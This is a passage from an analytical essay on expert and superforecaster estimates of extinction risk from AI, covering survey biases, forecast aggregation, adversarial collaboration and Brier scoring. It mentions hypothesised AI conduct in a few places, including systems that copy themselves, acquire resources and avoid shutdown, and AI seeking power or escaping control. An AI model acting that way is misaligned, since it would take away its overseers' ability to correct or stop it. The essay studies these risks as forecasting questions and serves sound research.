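The spread within each group is far larger than the gap between the medians. Eighty-eight superforecasters estimated the probability of extinction through AI by 2100, and the highest estimate was about 100 billion times the lowest nonzero one. A few participants answered zero. Of the 29 AI experts who answered, nearly all gave figures between one in a thousand and near certainty, and two gave far lower figures.

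A ratio of 100 billion exaggerates the disagreement, though. Someone who says one in a million and someone who says one in a trillion both think AI will not wipe out humanity, and would probably support the same policies. An expert who says 0.1% and one who says 90% would not support the same policies, even though the ratio is only 900.

Participants who gave high figures for the risk from AI also tended to give high figures for nuclear weapons and engineered disease. Knowledge of AI can't fully explain this. Some people may expect the world to be more dangerous, or may write 1% for a small risk where others would write 0.001%.

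Forecasters with better reciprocal scores tended to give lower estimates of risk. The top fifth of superforecasters by this measure gave a median probability of 0.088% for extinction through AI by 2100, compared with 0.38% for all superforecasters. This is weak evidence that the low figures are right. Superforecasters scored higher than experts only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters, and they are a fairly small group who have often discussed forecasts together. The two groups were about equally good at predicting experts.

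After the tournament, the organisers asked participants for the probability of extinction by 2100 if AGI arrives by 2070. Superforecasters who answered gave 1%, and AI experts gave 6%. Without that assumption, they had given 0.225% and 2% respectively for extinction caused by AI. These increases are not good evidence that much of the disagreement depends on timelines, or of how much participants thought AGI would add to the risk. The later question did not require AI to be the cause, and the main tournament's medians for extinction from any cause were already 1% and 6%, so the increases may reflect the broader question.

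The results also depend on who took part. About 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. The organisers found experts hard to recruit, and 51% of those who started dropped out, compared with 19% of superforecasters. The experts who stayed for months of debate about extinction risk were probably more interested in the subject than their colleagues. Some participants also complained of careless answers, such as giving an event a higher probability of happening by 2030 than by 2050.

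The background material may also have influenced the forecasts. It listed seven earlier estimates of AI risk, four of which were exactly 5%. One participant, who gave 22%, suspected that others had treated a well-known estimate of 10% as the extreme and were reluctant to go above it.

### Percentages and "1 in X"

The organisers also surveyed 912 college graduates from the general public. When asked for a percentage, the median respondent gave a 5% chance of human extinction by 2100 and a 2% chance of extinction through AI. These answers are close to the experts'.

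In a follow-up, the organisers asked people from the same sample to fill in X in "a 1-in-X chance" and showed them ten examples, including a coin landing tails (1 in 2), death by lightning (1 in 300,000) and a newborn one day becoming US president (1 in 10 million). The median estimate of the chance of extinction fell from 5% to 1 in 15 million, a factor of 750,000. For extinction through AI, it fell from 2% to 1 in 30 million, a factor of 600,000.

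The follow-up changed both the format and the examples, so it can't show how much each contributed. Both could matter. People mostly write percentages as whole numbers, so someone who thinks extinction is possible but very unlikely may write 1% or 5% for that reason alone. With "1 in X", the same person has to choose among thousands, millions and billions, and may use the examples as a guide.

Respondents who were given more help gave lower answers, but those answers are not necessarily more accurate. The XPT's superforecasters put the probability of extinction by 2100 from natural causes, such as asteroids and volcanoes, at 0.0043%, or about 1 in 23,000. A total risk of 1 in 15 million would be about 650 times lower than their figure for natural hazards alone. Most of these respondents probably had no definite probability in mind and took one from the question.

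The "1 in X" format can also mislead people. *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023) advises against using it to compare risks, because people may take 1 in 700 for a bigger risk than 1 in 500. For probabilities below 1%, it recommends expected frequencies, such as 3 people in every 10,000, rather than percentages with decimals. To find out what lay respondents believe, an analyst could ask in both formats and distrust any answer that changed greatly.

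Nobody knows whether experts are as easily swayed, because the experts in the XPT never saw the second format. A staff member at the institute expected a smaller effect on them, since most experts had formed a view beforehand and superforecasters are used to probabilities. Some evidence supports the second point. Jeffrey Friedman, a political scientist at Dartmouth College, told the US Holocaust Memorial Museum that forecasters he had studied gained most from precision when they described very small probabilities. But even a smaller effect could be large, since lowering the AI experts' estimate by a factor of only 100 would take it from 3% to 0.03%.

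AI Impacts gives several reasons to think that AI authors who wrote 5% meant it. Someone whose real estimate was one in a million, and who felt obliged to enter a whole number, would more naturally write 0 or 1. Many respondents gave 10%, 20% or 50%, and it would be odd if they meant those figures while others wrote 5% to mean almost zero. Authors who had thought a lot about smarter-than-human machines, and so had probably seen comparisons with other small risks, gave figures similar to or somewhat higher than everyone else's.

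These arguments are stronger for 5% than for 1%. AI Impacts itself suspects that many answers of 0% and 1% would be better expressed as tiny fractions of a percent. Changing those answers would barely alter the median or the mean, but the doubt about them makes any claim about how many researchers "see at least a 1% risk" unreliable.

### Leading questions and missing respondents

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take AI Impacts' 2023 survey after reading the questions. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he objects that many of them are written from the perspective of people who already fear extinction. Some told respondents to assume that high-level machine intelligence will be built, which not every researcher accepts, and he thinks almost any answer to such a question could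 support an alarming conclusion. He also doubts that most respondents analyzed the risk carefully before giving a number.

The point about HLMI applies only to the question on good and bad outcomes, which stated the assumption explicitly. The three extinction questions did not, and their medians were still 5% or 10%. Dietterich's wider complaint is harder to answer, because asking for the probability of extinction makes extinction seem worth considering, and few respondents would have raised it unprompted. The figure was higher when the question mentioned loss of control, so a few extra words can change the result.

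Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part in the survey and regretted it, because the questions didn't say how extinction would happen. Naming a cause would not easily fix this, because respondents gave their highest estimates to the version of the question that did. Katja Grace told Scientific American that it is important to know whether most AI researchers consider extinction a real concern. The survey can help show this even if its figures are poor forecasts. It shows, for example, that some people who work on AI are worried.

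Critics also ask whether worried people were more likely to reply. Self-selection can have a large effect. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that when organisers put nearly the same question to the audience before a public event at Harvard on the dangers of AI, the mean answer was 50.5%, against 16.2% for the AI authors. The years between the two surveys and some changes in wording may explain part of that difference, but people who attend an event on the subject are clearly not typical.

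In October 2025, AI Impacts replied to this criticism of its survey. It cited the neutral invitation, the payments, and how few people left after seeing the questions. Extinction first came up on the third page, and only about 15% of people who looked at the questions left without answering any. Of those who answered at least one, 95% reached the end, so few can have quit in protest at the later questions.

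Respondents who had thought "a little" or "very little" about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines also gave a median probability of 5% for extinction or disempowerment. This is the best evidence in the reply, because such people are unlikely to have joined the survey out of fear of AI.

A smaller survey, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), finds that the AI experts least familiar with AI safety ideas are also the least concerned about catastrophe. This differs from the larger survey's result, but the two are compatible because a group can be less worried overall and still have a median of 5%. Together they suggest that too many safety researchers in a sample would raise the mean more than the median.

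The size of that effect is easy to estimate. At most 10.3% of AI Impacts' respondents said they had been particularly interested in smarter-than-human machines. If all of them were there because of their fears, and they gave an average estimate of 40%, removing them would lower the mean from 16.2% to about 13.5%, and the median would probably stay at or near 5%.

None of this shows what the 85% who did not reply believe. Margaret Mitchell of the AI company Hugging Face ignored her invitation because she doesn't usually answer requests for work from strangers. She suspects that junior researchers, who get less email, were more likely to reply, and she criticises AI Impacts for leaving out the main conferences on AI ethics. AI Impacts asked people who declined its 2024 survey for their reasons, but only 12 responded, which is too few to estimate anything. Two of them said, among other things,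 that they wanted to prevent consequences they expected from such research. The 5% median held up in every check that AI Impacts could make on the people who did respond, and a few activists probably didn't produce it, but the true median for the field could be somewhat lower or higher.

### Combining the answers

Journalists can report that AI researchers see a 5% risk or a 16% risk from the same 1,321 answers, because the first figure is the median and the second is the mean. High estimates can pull the mean far above the median. For example, if five forecasters put the probability of extinction at 0.01%, 1%, 5%, 20% and 90%, their median is 5% and their mean is 23%.

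A third method uses odds, the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. A forecast of 20% is odds of 0.2 / 0.8, or 0.25. The geometric mean of the odds is the fifth root of their product:

(0.0001 × 0.0101 × 0.0526 × 0.25 × 9)^(1/5) ≈ 0.041

Converting back to a probability, 0.041 / 1.041 is about 4%. The three methods respond very differently when one person changes their mind:

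| Forecasts | Mean | Median | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 23% | 5% | 4% |
| 90% becomes 30% | 11% | 5% | 2.2% |
| 0.01% becomes one in a billion | 23% | 5% | 0.4% |

The mean suits someone who thinks one of the five forecasters has the right picture of the world but has no idea which. It depends mostly on the highest answers. The forecaster who says 90% contributes 18 of the 23 percentage points, while changing the most sceptical answer from 0.01% to one in a billion would barely change the mean.

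The median is the middle answer when the answers are put in order, so a single extreme answer can't move it far. It suits someone who trusts forecasters to know roughly whether the risk is high or low but doesn't trust their extreme figures. However, it leaves out real information, such as a forecaster's good reasons for moving from 30% to 90%.

With the geometric mean of odds, the analyst treats the forecasts as imperfect readings of a single quantity and compares them by ratio, so moving from 1% to 0.1% counts for about as much as moving from 0.1% to 0.01%. The result is also the same whether the analyst combines the forecasts before or after updating on new evidence. Suppose all five forecasters learn something that is three times as likely if humanity is heading for extinction as if it isn't. Each forecaster's odds triple, so the combined odds triple too, and the combined forecast rises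 from 4% to 11%. With the arithmetic mean, the order matters. Averaging the five updated forecasts gives 31%, but updating the original average of 23% gives 48%. Updating the average also shifts weight towards the forecasters whose theories the evidence supports.

The geometric mean's weakness is that it is sensitive to very small numbers. A single answer of zero makes the combined forecast zero, however high the other answers are. Several XPT participants answered zero, so an analyst would have to replace those zeros with some small number, and the choice would affect the result. The "1 in X" experiment shows that a change of format can also move small numbers the most.

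Combining forecasts improves accuracy on questions that can be checked. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, the median of the XPT's short-run forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual. That is a good reason to prefer a group's forecast to one person's, but it can't show which method is best for forecasting extinction.

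The choice between the mean and the median therefore depends on the purpose. The mean is best suited to deciding how much to spend on prevention, because the expected loss rises in proportion to the probability. But this holds only if the people who say 90% deserve as much weight as everyone else, and giving them that weight accounts for much of the difference between the AI authors' median of 5% and their mean of 16%.

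## Why argument has not closed the gap

When two people disagree about the risk from AI, they can look for a crux, a question whose answer would bring them closer together. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, show how to measure one. In their example, Alice gives AI a 20% chance of causing an existential catastrophe by 2100. She also sees a 35% chance that by 2030 some AI system will be able to copy itself and avoid shutdown. If that happens she will raise her 20% to 28%, and if it doesn't she will lower it to 15.7%. She can't know in advance which way she will move, but she can work out how far she expects to:

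0.35 × 8 points + 0.65 × 4.3 points ≈ 5.6 points

Rosenberg and colleagues define a question's value of information as the expected change in a person's forecast from learning the answer. A question scores zero if someone at 20% would stay there whatever the answer. They calculate the change on a logarithmic scale because they think a move from 0.1% to 0.2% often matters more than one from 15% to 18%.

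Alice could change her view a lot without getting any closer to Bob's, so the researchers compare the present gap between two people's views with the gap the two can expect once the answer to a question is known. For some questions, the expected gap is wider than the present one.

A person's current estimate limits how far she can expect it to move. Alice's two possible future estimates, weighted by their probabilities, must average 20%, her present estimate, since otherwise she should change her mind now. For the same reason, a sceptic who gives a catastrophe a 0.1% chance can't consistently see more than a 10% chance of later raising it to 1%. Few questions will look like good cruxes to her unless they concern events she thinks very unlikely.

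### What debate changed in the XPT

*Forecasting existential risks* (Karger 2023) reports that experts and superforecasters in the 2022 persuasion tournament (XPT) hardly converged after months of debate and millions of words. The paper describes this as puzzling because both groups had an incentive to persuade.

The two groups often agreed about the near future. Superforecasters expected an AI system to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, and experts expected it in 2030. They disagreed far more about extinction by 2100, where their probability estimates differed by a factor of eight.

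Several readers blamed the tournament for the remaining disagreement. Scott Alexander suspected that many participants had never met the arguments for extinction risk before, and that they couldn't absorb them in a couple of months while also working on a dozen other questions. One participant noticed that team discussions tailed off. Another, Peter McCluskey, admitted he had been unprepared to explain why AI was underhyped, because he had mostly forgotten that smart people thought it was overhyped.

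### Eleven sceptics and eleven concerned participants

The Forecasting Research Institute tested these complaints in April and May 2023 with an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree. It recruited 11 sceptics from the XPT who had put the chance of extinction from AI below 1% and had given good reasons. Nine of them were superforecasters. The 11 concerned participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject. Some of these had been recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that funded the project.

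The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31. Sceptics read a series of essays on AI by Holden Karnofsky and could question specialists from organisations such as Google DeepMind. Every two weeks, each participant had a call with someone from the other side, and both had to summarise the other's view before looking for the points their disagreement depended on.

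"Existential catastrophe" here meant either extinction or a collapse that, for at least a million years, keeps the human population below one million or world output below $1 trillion a year. A future in which people live on under permanent AI control would not count.

After eight weeks, the sceptics' median had risen from 0.10% to 0.12% and the concerned group's had fallen from 25% to 20%. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised them. But three of the six cited how governments and the public had reacted to AI that spring, just after the release of GPT-4, so this small convergence came partly from the news.

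The disagreement doesn't seem to come from misunderstanding. In a final survey, participants listed the best arguments on each side, and the concerned group's list of sceptical arguments closely matched the sceptics' own: many things would have to go wrong, killing everyone is hard, and the case for danger is mostly theoretical. The sceptics listed the concerned group's arguments about as accurately. Rosenberg and colleagues allow that a deeper kind of understanding may take longer than two months to develop.

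### The best cruxes

Participants and organisers came up with about 250 ideas for cruxes. They made quick forecasts on 33 of them, taking about ten minutes for each, and spent about an hour on each of four.

The best crux was whether METR, which tests AI systems, or a similar group will conclude by the end of 2030 that AI models can replicate on their own, acquire resources and avoid being shut down in the wild. It was the strongest crux for 49 of the 121 possible pairs of one sceptic and one concerned participant, while the next best was the strongest for seven.

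The middle pair in the ranking on this question was a sceptic, alias Blake, at 0.2%, and a concerned participant, alias Yael, at 22.9%.

| | Chance that evaluators find these abilities | Risk if they do | Risk if they don't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blake | 15% | 0.22% | 0.196% |
| Yael | 31.5% | 30.5% | 19.4% |

Their gap is now 22.7 percentage points. A positive finding would widen it to about 30.3 points and a negative one would narrow it to 19.2. The geometric mean of their odds gives a 22% chance of a positive finding, which makes the expected gap about 21.7 points. So the best crux in the project should bring this pair about one point closer. On the logarithmic measure that Rosenberg and colleagues use, it removes 5.35% of the disagreement.

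Most of the expected convergence comes from the concerned group lowering its estimates slightly if evaluators find nothing by 2030, which is the more likely outcome. A positive finding would raise the median sceptic's estimate from 0.1% to 1%, but the median sceptic gives such a finding only a 1% chance.

Several popular topics of debate turned out to be useless as cruxes. Neither the median sceptic nor the median concerned participant would change their estimate if the American economy grew by an average of 4% a year to 2030, or if the government required testing before AI systems go on the market. Ten participants said they would raise their estimate of the risk if the world economy grew by more than 15% in some year before 2070, eight said they would lower it and four said they would do neither. Some thought such growth would show that people can control powerful AI, and others saw it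 as a sign that dangerous AI was near.

For each side, the most informative question about the years to 2030 was whether people like themselves would change their minds. If at least three of five named alignment researchers halved their estimates of the risk, the median concerned participant would drop from 25% to 6%. Seven of the nine sceptics who answered wouldn't change their estimates. Learning the answer to this question would therefore be expected to widen the median pair's disagreement by about 10%. The concerned participants probably meant that they would expect to be persuaded by the same reasons as their colleagues, rather than that they would copy them. If researchers they trust have become less worried by 2030, there is probably a good reason for it.

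These figures are rough. When the concerned group spent ten minutes considering the possibility that AI kills people in two separate and escalating incidents by 2030, their median estimate of the risk if that happened was 37%. When they spent an hour on a version of the same question, it was 17%, lower than their original estimate. People may also be poor judges of what would change their estimates. Concerned participants mostly said that new AI policies would make little difference, but several later lowered their estimates because policymakers had started paying attention.

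No single crux explained much, but several together might have explained more. The organisers didn't ask how participants would react to combinations of events.

### Closer agreement over a thousand years

The two groups appear to disagree far less about a longer period and a wider range of harms. At a participant's suggestion, the organisers asked about three bad outcomes from AI: extinction, the loss of half the human population, or a fall in average well-being to below 4 on a ten-point scale. The table gives the median probability that at least one of them happens.

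| Period | Concerned | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| Next thousand years | 40% | 30% |

(The rows don't add up exactly because each figure is a separate median.)

Much of the disagreement is about timing. Both groups thought AI would probably outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant cognitive work by 2100, with a median probability of 90% among the sceptics and 88% among the concerned. But the concerned group's median date for AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450. Sceptics thought that a long tail of important tasks would still need people, that robots would lag behind, and that societies might choose not to deploy powerful AI widely. The median sceptic put the probability of that last outcome at 20%, compared with 4% in the concerned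 group.

The agreement is weaker than 30% and 40% suggest, because the list mixes extinction with outcomes that people could survive. The groups remain far apart on extinction this century, especially when no human intends it. The concerned group's median for AI deliberately causing extinction by 2100 was 12% and the sceptics' was 0.02%, a ratio of 600. For people using AI to cause extinction, the medians were 0.5% and 0.03%, a ratio of about 17. Nobody has shown any skill at forecasting as far ahead as 3023, but those forecasts still show that the sceptics don't think AI is harmless, even though several of them called a 1% risk of extinction far too high.

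### Does knowing the arguments make people worry?

The sceptics in the collaboration had studied the case for concern. Most AI researchers haven't, so unfamiliarity might explain more of their disagreement. Severin Field tested this idea in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*. He emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had written machine-learning papers, and 111 responded. About two thirds of the respondents were academics, 16% worked in industry and 9% in AI safety.

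Respondents' answers clustered into two outlooks. Some see AI as a controllable tool. They tend to agree that future systems will have no goals of their own, that "we can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly", and that talk of catastrophe is overblown. Others see advanced AI as an agent that may escape control. They expect it to develop drives towards self-preservation and think technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. The two outlooks overlap. Some 77% of respondents agreed that researchers should be concerned and 43% agreed that the risks are generally overstated, so at least about a fifth must have agreed with both.

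Many respondents didn't know the basic vocabulary of AI safety. Instrumental convergence is the idea that agents with very different goals will tend to seek the same means, such as resources and their own survival. Only 21% knew it well or fairly well, and 63% had at most heard the term. Those who knew it better were less likely to call the risks overstated, but the correlation was only −0.23, or about 5% of the variation in that answer. The contrast was sharper for scalable oversight, the study of methods for supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors. Among people familiar with it, 15% thought we could always turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41% of the rest.

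Field suggests that some scepticism comes from not knowing the research. But the correlation he found between familiarity with safety terms and worry about AI would look the same if people who were already worried chose to read about safety or work in it. This is a serious possibility because most of the safety researchers in his sample came from a single fellowship on AI risk, and the safety researchers agreed far less than academics that the risks are overstated (an average of 1.6 on a five-point scale, against 3.3). The correlation is weak enough that about ten people who are both very worried and very familiar with the terms could produce much of it.

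An experiment can separate the two readings, and Field's survey included a small one. He randomly assigned respondents one of four short texts: a summary of the alignment problem by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, two other warnings about technology, and a magazine article that mentioned neither AGI nor extinction. Opinions shifted slightly towards concern, but not enough to rule out chance. This counts against the idea that brief exposure to the arguments is enough to change minds. It provides little evidence about longer study, and only 87 people reached the last part of the survey.

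Results from the Harvard event give some support to the other reading. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports that after an hour of talk and questions, attendees who had known little about the subject raised their estimates by an average of 12 percentage points, while those who had read a great deal raised theirs by 3. None of the ten self-described experts raised their estimates, and two lowered them. So arguments can change newcomers' views, at least briefly. But there was no comparison group, the speaker co-wrote the study, and people who have just heard a warning may feel some pressure to report more worry. Familiarity with the subject was also unrelated to how worried attendees were when they arrived, which fits neither reading well, perhaps because nearly everyone who chose to attend was already worried.

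People new to the arguments probably become somewhat more concerned when they learn them, and people who are already concerned are probably more likely to learn them. Neither effect can explain why the sceptics who spent 80 hours on the subject raised their estimate only from 0.10% to 0.12%.

### A chain of premises

The form of the argument for existential risk from AI is a better clue to why the disagreement persists. The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith set the argument out as six premises in his report *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, first circulated in 2021. He gave each premise a probability that assumes the earlier premises are true.

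| Premise | Carlsmith's probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| By 2070, people can build AI systems that plan strategically and outperform humans at important tasks | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Systems that don't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than attractive ones that do | 40% | 21% |
| Some deployed systems seek power and do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
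| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5% |

Carlsmith later raised his overall figure to more than 10%. Estimates from the report's reviewers ranged from 0.00002%, by the philosopher David Thorstad, to more than 77%, by Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.

Multiplying probabilities can easily produce such a range. Someone who gives each of six premises 80% gets 0.8⁶, or 26%, for the conclusion, while someone who gives each 40% gets 0.4⁶, or 0.4%. They differ by a factor of two on every premise and by a factor of 64 on the conclusion. If real disagreements work this way, they have no single crux, and settling one premise would still leave the two people a factor of 32 apart. This may partly explain why the best question in the adversarial collaboration did so little to close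 the gap.

Sceptics in that project often reasoned that extinction needs several unlikely things to happen in turn, so it must be very unlikely. Three of them named the length of this chain as their main disagreement with the other side. A concerned participant with the alias Teshi pointed out that the same argument works in reverse. If survival requires that researchers solve alignment, developers use the solution, and nobody else deploys an unsafe system, and each has an 80% chance, then the chance of survival is only 51%. Teshi called the sceptics' approach "default-success" and the other "default-failure". The arithmetic is sound in both cases, but the result depends on which outcome a person thinks needs explaining.

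A chain also covers only one route to disaster. Carlsmith's estimate, for example, was never meant to include deliberate misuse of AI. If there were five independent routes with a 5% chance each, the total risk would be 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%. Long chains also mislead when people forget that each probability should assume the earlier steps have already happened. In August 2015 the statistician Nate Silver divided Donald Trump's path to the Republican nomination into six stages, gave him about a 50% chance at each, and arrived at 2%. But a candidate who has survived four stages is stronger than he looked at the start, so the later probabilities should have been higher. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the AI safety field, calls this mistake the multiple-stage fallacy.

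These objections show that a low product doesn't prove the risk is low, but they don't show that the risk is high. Listing routes can also bias an estimate, because people tend to think a danger is more likely when they can picture it, as the AI authors' answers about loss of control suggested. A careful forecaster would work through the chain in both directions and be suspicious if the two answers didn't match.

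### Starting points, standards, selection and interests

The sceptics and the concerned group started from different comparisons. The sceptics noted that the world usually changes slowly and that humanity has been around for hundreds of thousands of years. The concerned group noted that on most continents, many large mammals died out when humans, a more intelligent species, arrived. Both groups accepted that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence, but the sceptics thought the extraordinary claim was that AI would kill everyone, while the concerned group thought it was that people would survive alongside something much smarter than they are.

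People who start this far apart can still disagree widely after seeing a lot of the same evidence. Suppose one person puts the probability of catastrophe at 0.1% and another puts it at 20%, and both learn something that is ten times as likely if a catastrophe is coming as if it isn't. Their odds both rise tenfold, which takes the first to 1% and the second to 71%. To bring the sceptic up to 20%, the evidence would have to be about 250 times as likely if a catastrophe is coming, and two months of conversation rarely produces evidence that strong.

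They also disagreed about what counts as evidence. The concerned put more weight on theoretical arguments with several steps, and sceptics wanted demonstrations. If alignment researchers came to agree on a theoretical solution, the median concerned participant would lower their estimate of the risk to 2%, while the median sceptic wouldn't change theirs. An example from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, helps explain this. Someone knows that one side of a die has a star and two sides don't, and knows nothing about the other three. She might reasonably say 1/6 when asked how confident she is that a star will come up, counting only the side she knows about, and 4/6 when asked whether a star could come up, counting the three unknown sides too. Most of what would settle the risk from AI is still unknown, and sceptics tend to treat that risk like the first question and the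 concerned like the second.

Selection, both by the organisers and into the safety field, explains why the groups started so far apart, but not why they kept their views once they were talking. Selection could explain that only if the groups also differed in something people brought with them, such as temperament. The organisers noticed that sceptics answered emails more readily and met more deadlines, and some early readers guessed that the concerned group might be more open to new experience, but nobody measured either trait.

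It is easy to allege that self-interest biases people on both sides. Safety researchers' careers depend on the danger being real, AI company employees would rather it weren't, and superforecasters have a reputation for not getting carried away. The limited evidence doesn't suggest a large effect, since the typical AI author in industry was no less worried than the typical one in a university. Self-interest could still affect which arguments people check, and none of these studies was designed to detect that.

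Different starting points and standards of evidence have the best support of these explanations, because they predict the collaboration's finding that the two groups could state each other's arguments and still hardly changed their views. But this support comes from 22 people chosen from the two ends of the debate, and people with less settled views may be easier to persuade.

Experts in other fields also fail to agree. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* reports on scholars who took part in adversarial collaborations on many subjects. About 34% said their beliefs had changed in some way, 24% said they had not, and 41% gave more complicated answers.

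### Should they move towards each other?

Philosophers call people epistemic peers if they are equally well informed about a question and equally good at judging it. In David Christensen's standard example, two friends who are equally good at arithmetic each work out their share of a restaurant bill, and one gets $43 and the other $45. Neither has any special reason to think the other made the mistake, so both should become less confident.

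Conciliationists such as Christensen and Adam Elga apply the same reasoning to disagreements in general. Thomas Kelly objects that the original evidence still counts. If one friend added up correctly and the other didn't, they are not in the same position, even if neither can tell who made the mistake. Another objection is that conciliationism seems to undermine itself, because many able philosophers reject it and, by its own standard, its supporters should therefore become less sure of it.

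As *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* explains, Robert Aumann proved that rational people can't disagree if they start with the same probabilities and their current beliefs and rationality are common knowledge between them. The sceptics and the concerned plainly don't start with the same probabilities, so the theorem doesn't require them to agree. But each still faces the awkward question of why their own starting point should be better than the other side's.

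One answer is that the other side aren't peers. Elga himself argued that in disputes like the one over abortion, people disagree about so many connected matters that neither side has neutral grounds for rating the other as equally reliable. The AI debate looks similar, since each group is indifferent to the other's experts. But this reasoning can be circular. A sceptic who distrusts alignment researchers only because they think AI is dangerous has used her conclusion to decide whose evidence to count. She needs an independent reason to distrust them, such as a record of bad forecasts.

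Two people who agree to split the difference between the groups' final medians, 0.12% and 20%, still have to choose how to average them. The ordinary average is 10%, while the geometric mean of odds gives 1.7%.

The case for changing one's estimate is strongest at the extremes. One sceptic began the project with an estimate of one in a billion. If she thought there was even a 1% chance that the concerned group was right to say 20%, her own estimate should have been at least 0.2%, which is two million times higher. She could reply that the same reasoning would make her take seriously every prophecy of doom with intelligent believers, and that nearly all of these have been wrong. That is a good reason to give the concerned group's view less weight than her own, but it can't justify one in a billion, which would require her to be almost certain that she had nothing to learn from 11 informed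 people. The concerned group should lower their estimates too. Someone at 20% who thinks the sceptics are as likely to be right as she is should come down to about 10%. A large gap would remain even after both sides had allowed for being wrong.

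## Which forecasters have been right so far

Sceptics who distrust alignment researchers, and researchers who distrust superforecasters, could justify their distrust by showing that the other group has forecast badly. Many forecasts about AI from 2021 to 2025 can now be checked, and several groups have scored them.

### How to score a forecast

The Brier score is the squared difference between the probability a forecaster gave and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect score is 0, the worst is 1, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25.

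In July 2025, AI systems reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Superforecasters in the 2022 persuasion tournament (XPT) had given this outcome a probability of 2.3%, and experts had given it 8.6%. Their scores are:

superforecasters: (0.023 − 1)² ≈ 0.955

experts: (0.086 − 1)² ≈ 0.835

Both scores are much worse than a coin toss would have scored. If AI had fallen short, the scores would have been 0.0005 and 0.007, and the superforecasters would have done slightly better. A single result can't show whether 8.6% was a sensible forecast in 2022, so scorers average over many questions.

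The Brier score, on which lower is better, also rewards honesty. A forecaster who thinks an event is 20% likely, and says so, expects to score 0.2 × 0.8² + 0.8 × 0.2², or 0.16. Saying 5% would raise her expected score to 0.18, and saying 50% would raise it to 0.25.

This method doesn't work for extinction. If it happens, nobody will be left to calculate the scores. If humanity reaches 2100, the XPT experts' 3% will score 0.0009 and the superforecasters' 0.38% will score about 0.00001. The lower forecast will get the better score, and a forecast of zero would beat both, even if the true risk had been 50% and people had been lucky. Waiting a few years doesn't help either, because both groups expect humanity to survive past 2030. Even the experts put the chance of extinction through AI by then at only 0.02%.

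### The persuasion tournament, three years on

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, published in September 2025, covers the 38 of 172 questions that had been answered by mid-2025. Superforecasters were about as accurate as experts answering questions in their own fields. The gap between the most and least accurate groups of participants was 0.18 standard deviations, which chance could easily produce. Educated members of the public did far worse, and their typical score would have ranked at about the 3rd percentile of participants.

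Both groups underestimated AI progress. The table shows the probability each group had assigned to what actually happened. The first three rows are benchmarks, standard tests for AI models.

| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
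| Gold at the Mathematical Olympiad | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

The experts were less wrong than the superforecasters about AI but weren't more accurate overall, partly because they overestimated progress in climate technology by more. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, compared with forecasts of 0.32 million from the superforecasters and 0.60 million from the experts. On these questions, the experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters in both AI and climate technology, which improved their relative accuracy only on AI.

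Individual forecasters in both groups failed to beat two simple rules, assuming no change and extending the current trend. The Forecasting Research Institute points out that such rules suit many of the questions, which concerned unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that move slowly. *Long range subjective probability* describes a similar result from Philip Tetlock's earlier research on political forecasts of one to five years, in which specialists had trouble beating extrapolation from base rates and hardly did better than experts from other fields.

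Participants' short-run accuracy did not show whose views on extinction to trust, although the organisers had hoped it would. The correlations between accuracy and estimates of long-term risks were all close to zero. This weakens the earlier finding that participants with better reciprocal scores saw less risk, since those scores measured how well people predicted each other, and accuracy about real events shows no such link. But only some of the 38 questions were about AI. A participant who was unusually good on AI and poor on hydrogen would look average, so accuracy on AI could still be related to worry about AI.

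Some earlier forecasters had also underestimated AI progress. Sarma and colleagues describe an experiment by the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt, who collected forecasts of benchmark scores from 2021 to 2023. AI experts and superforecasters both underestimated progress on the MATH benchmark, where the actual score fell in the far upper tail of their forecasts. The Metaculus crowd and Steinhardt were the best calibrated. By the second year, machine-learning researchers' forecasts had improved, but superforecasters' forecasts were still too low. An analysis published by Open Philanthropy found that forecasters in an earlier Metaculus tournament, with money at stake, had also underestimated progress on benchmarks.

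AI researchers haven't always underestimated the pace of progress, though. In an earlier survey by Katja Grace, 352 AI scientists gave dates for 32 milestones. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* concludes that, on a coarse grading, they got the pace about right.

### A survey of people who expected fast progress

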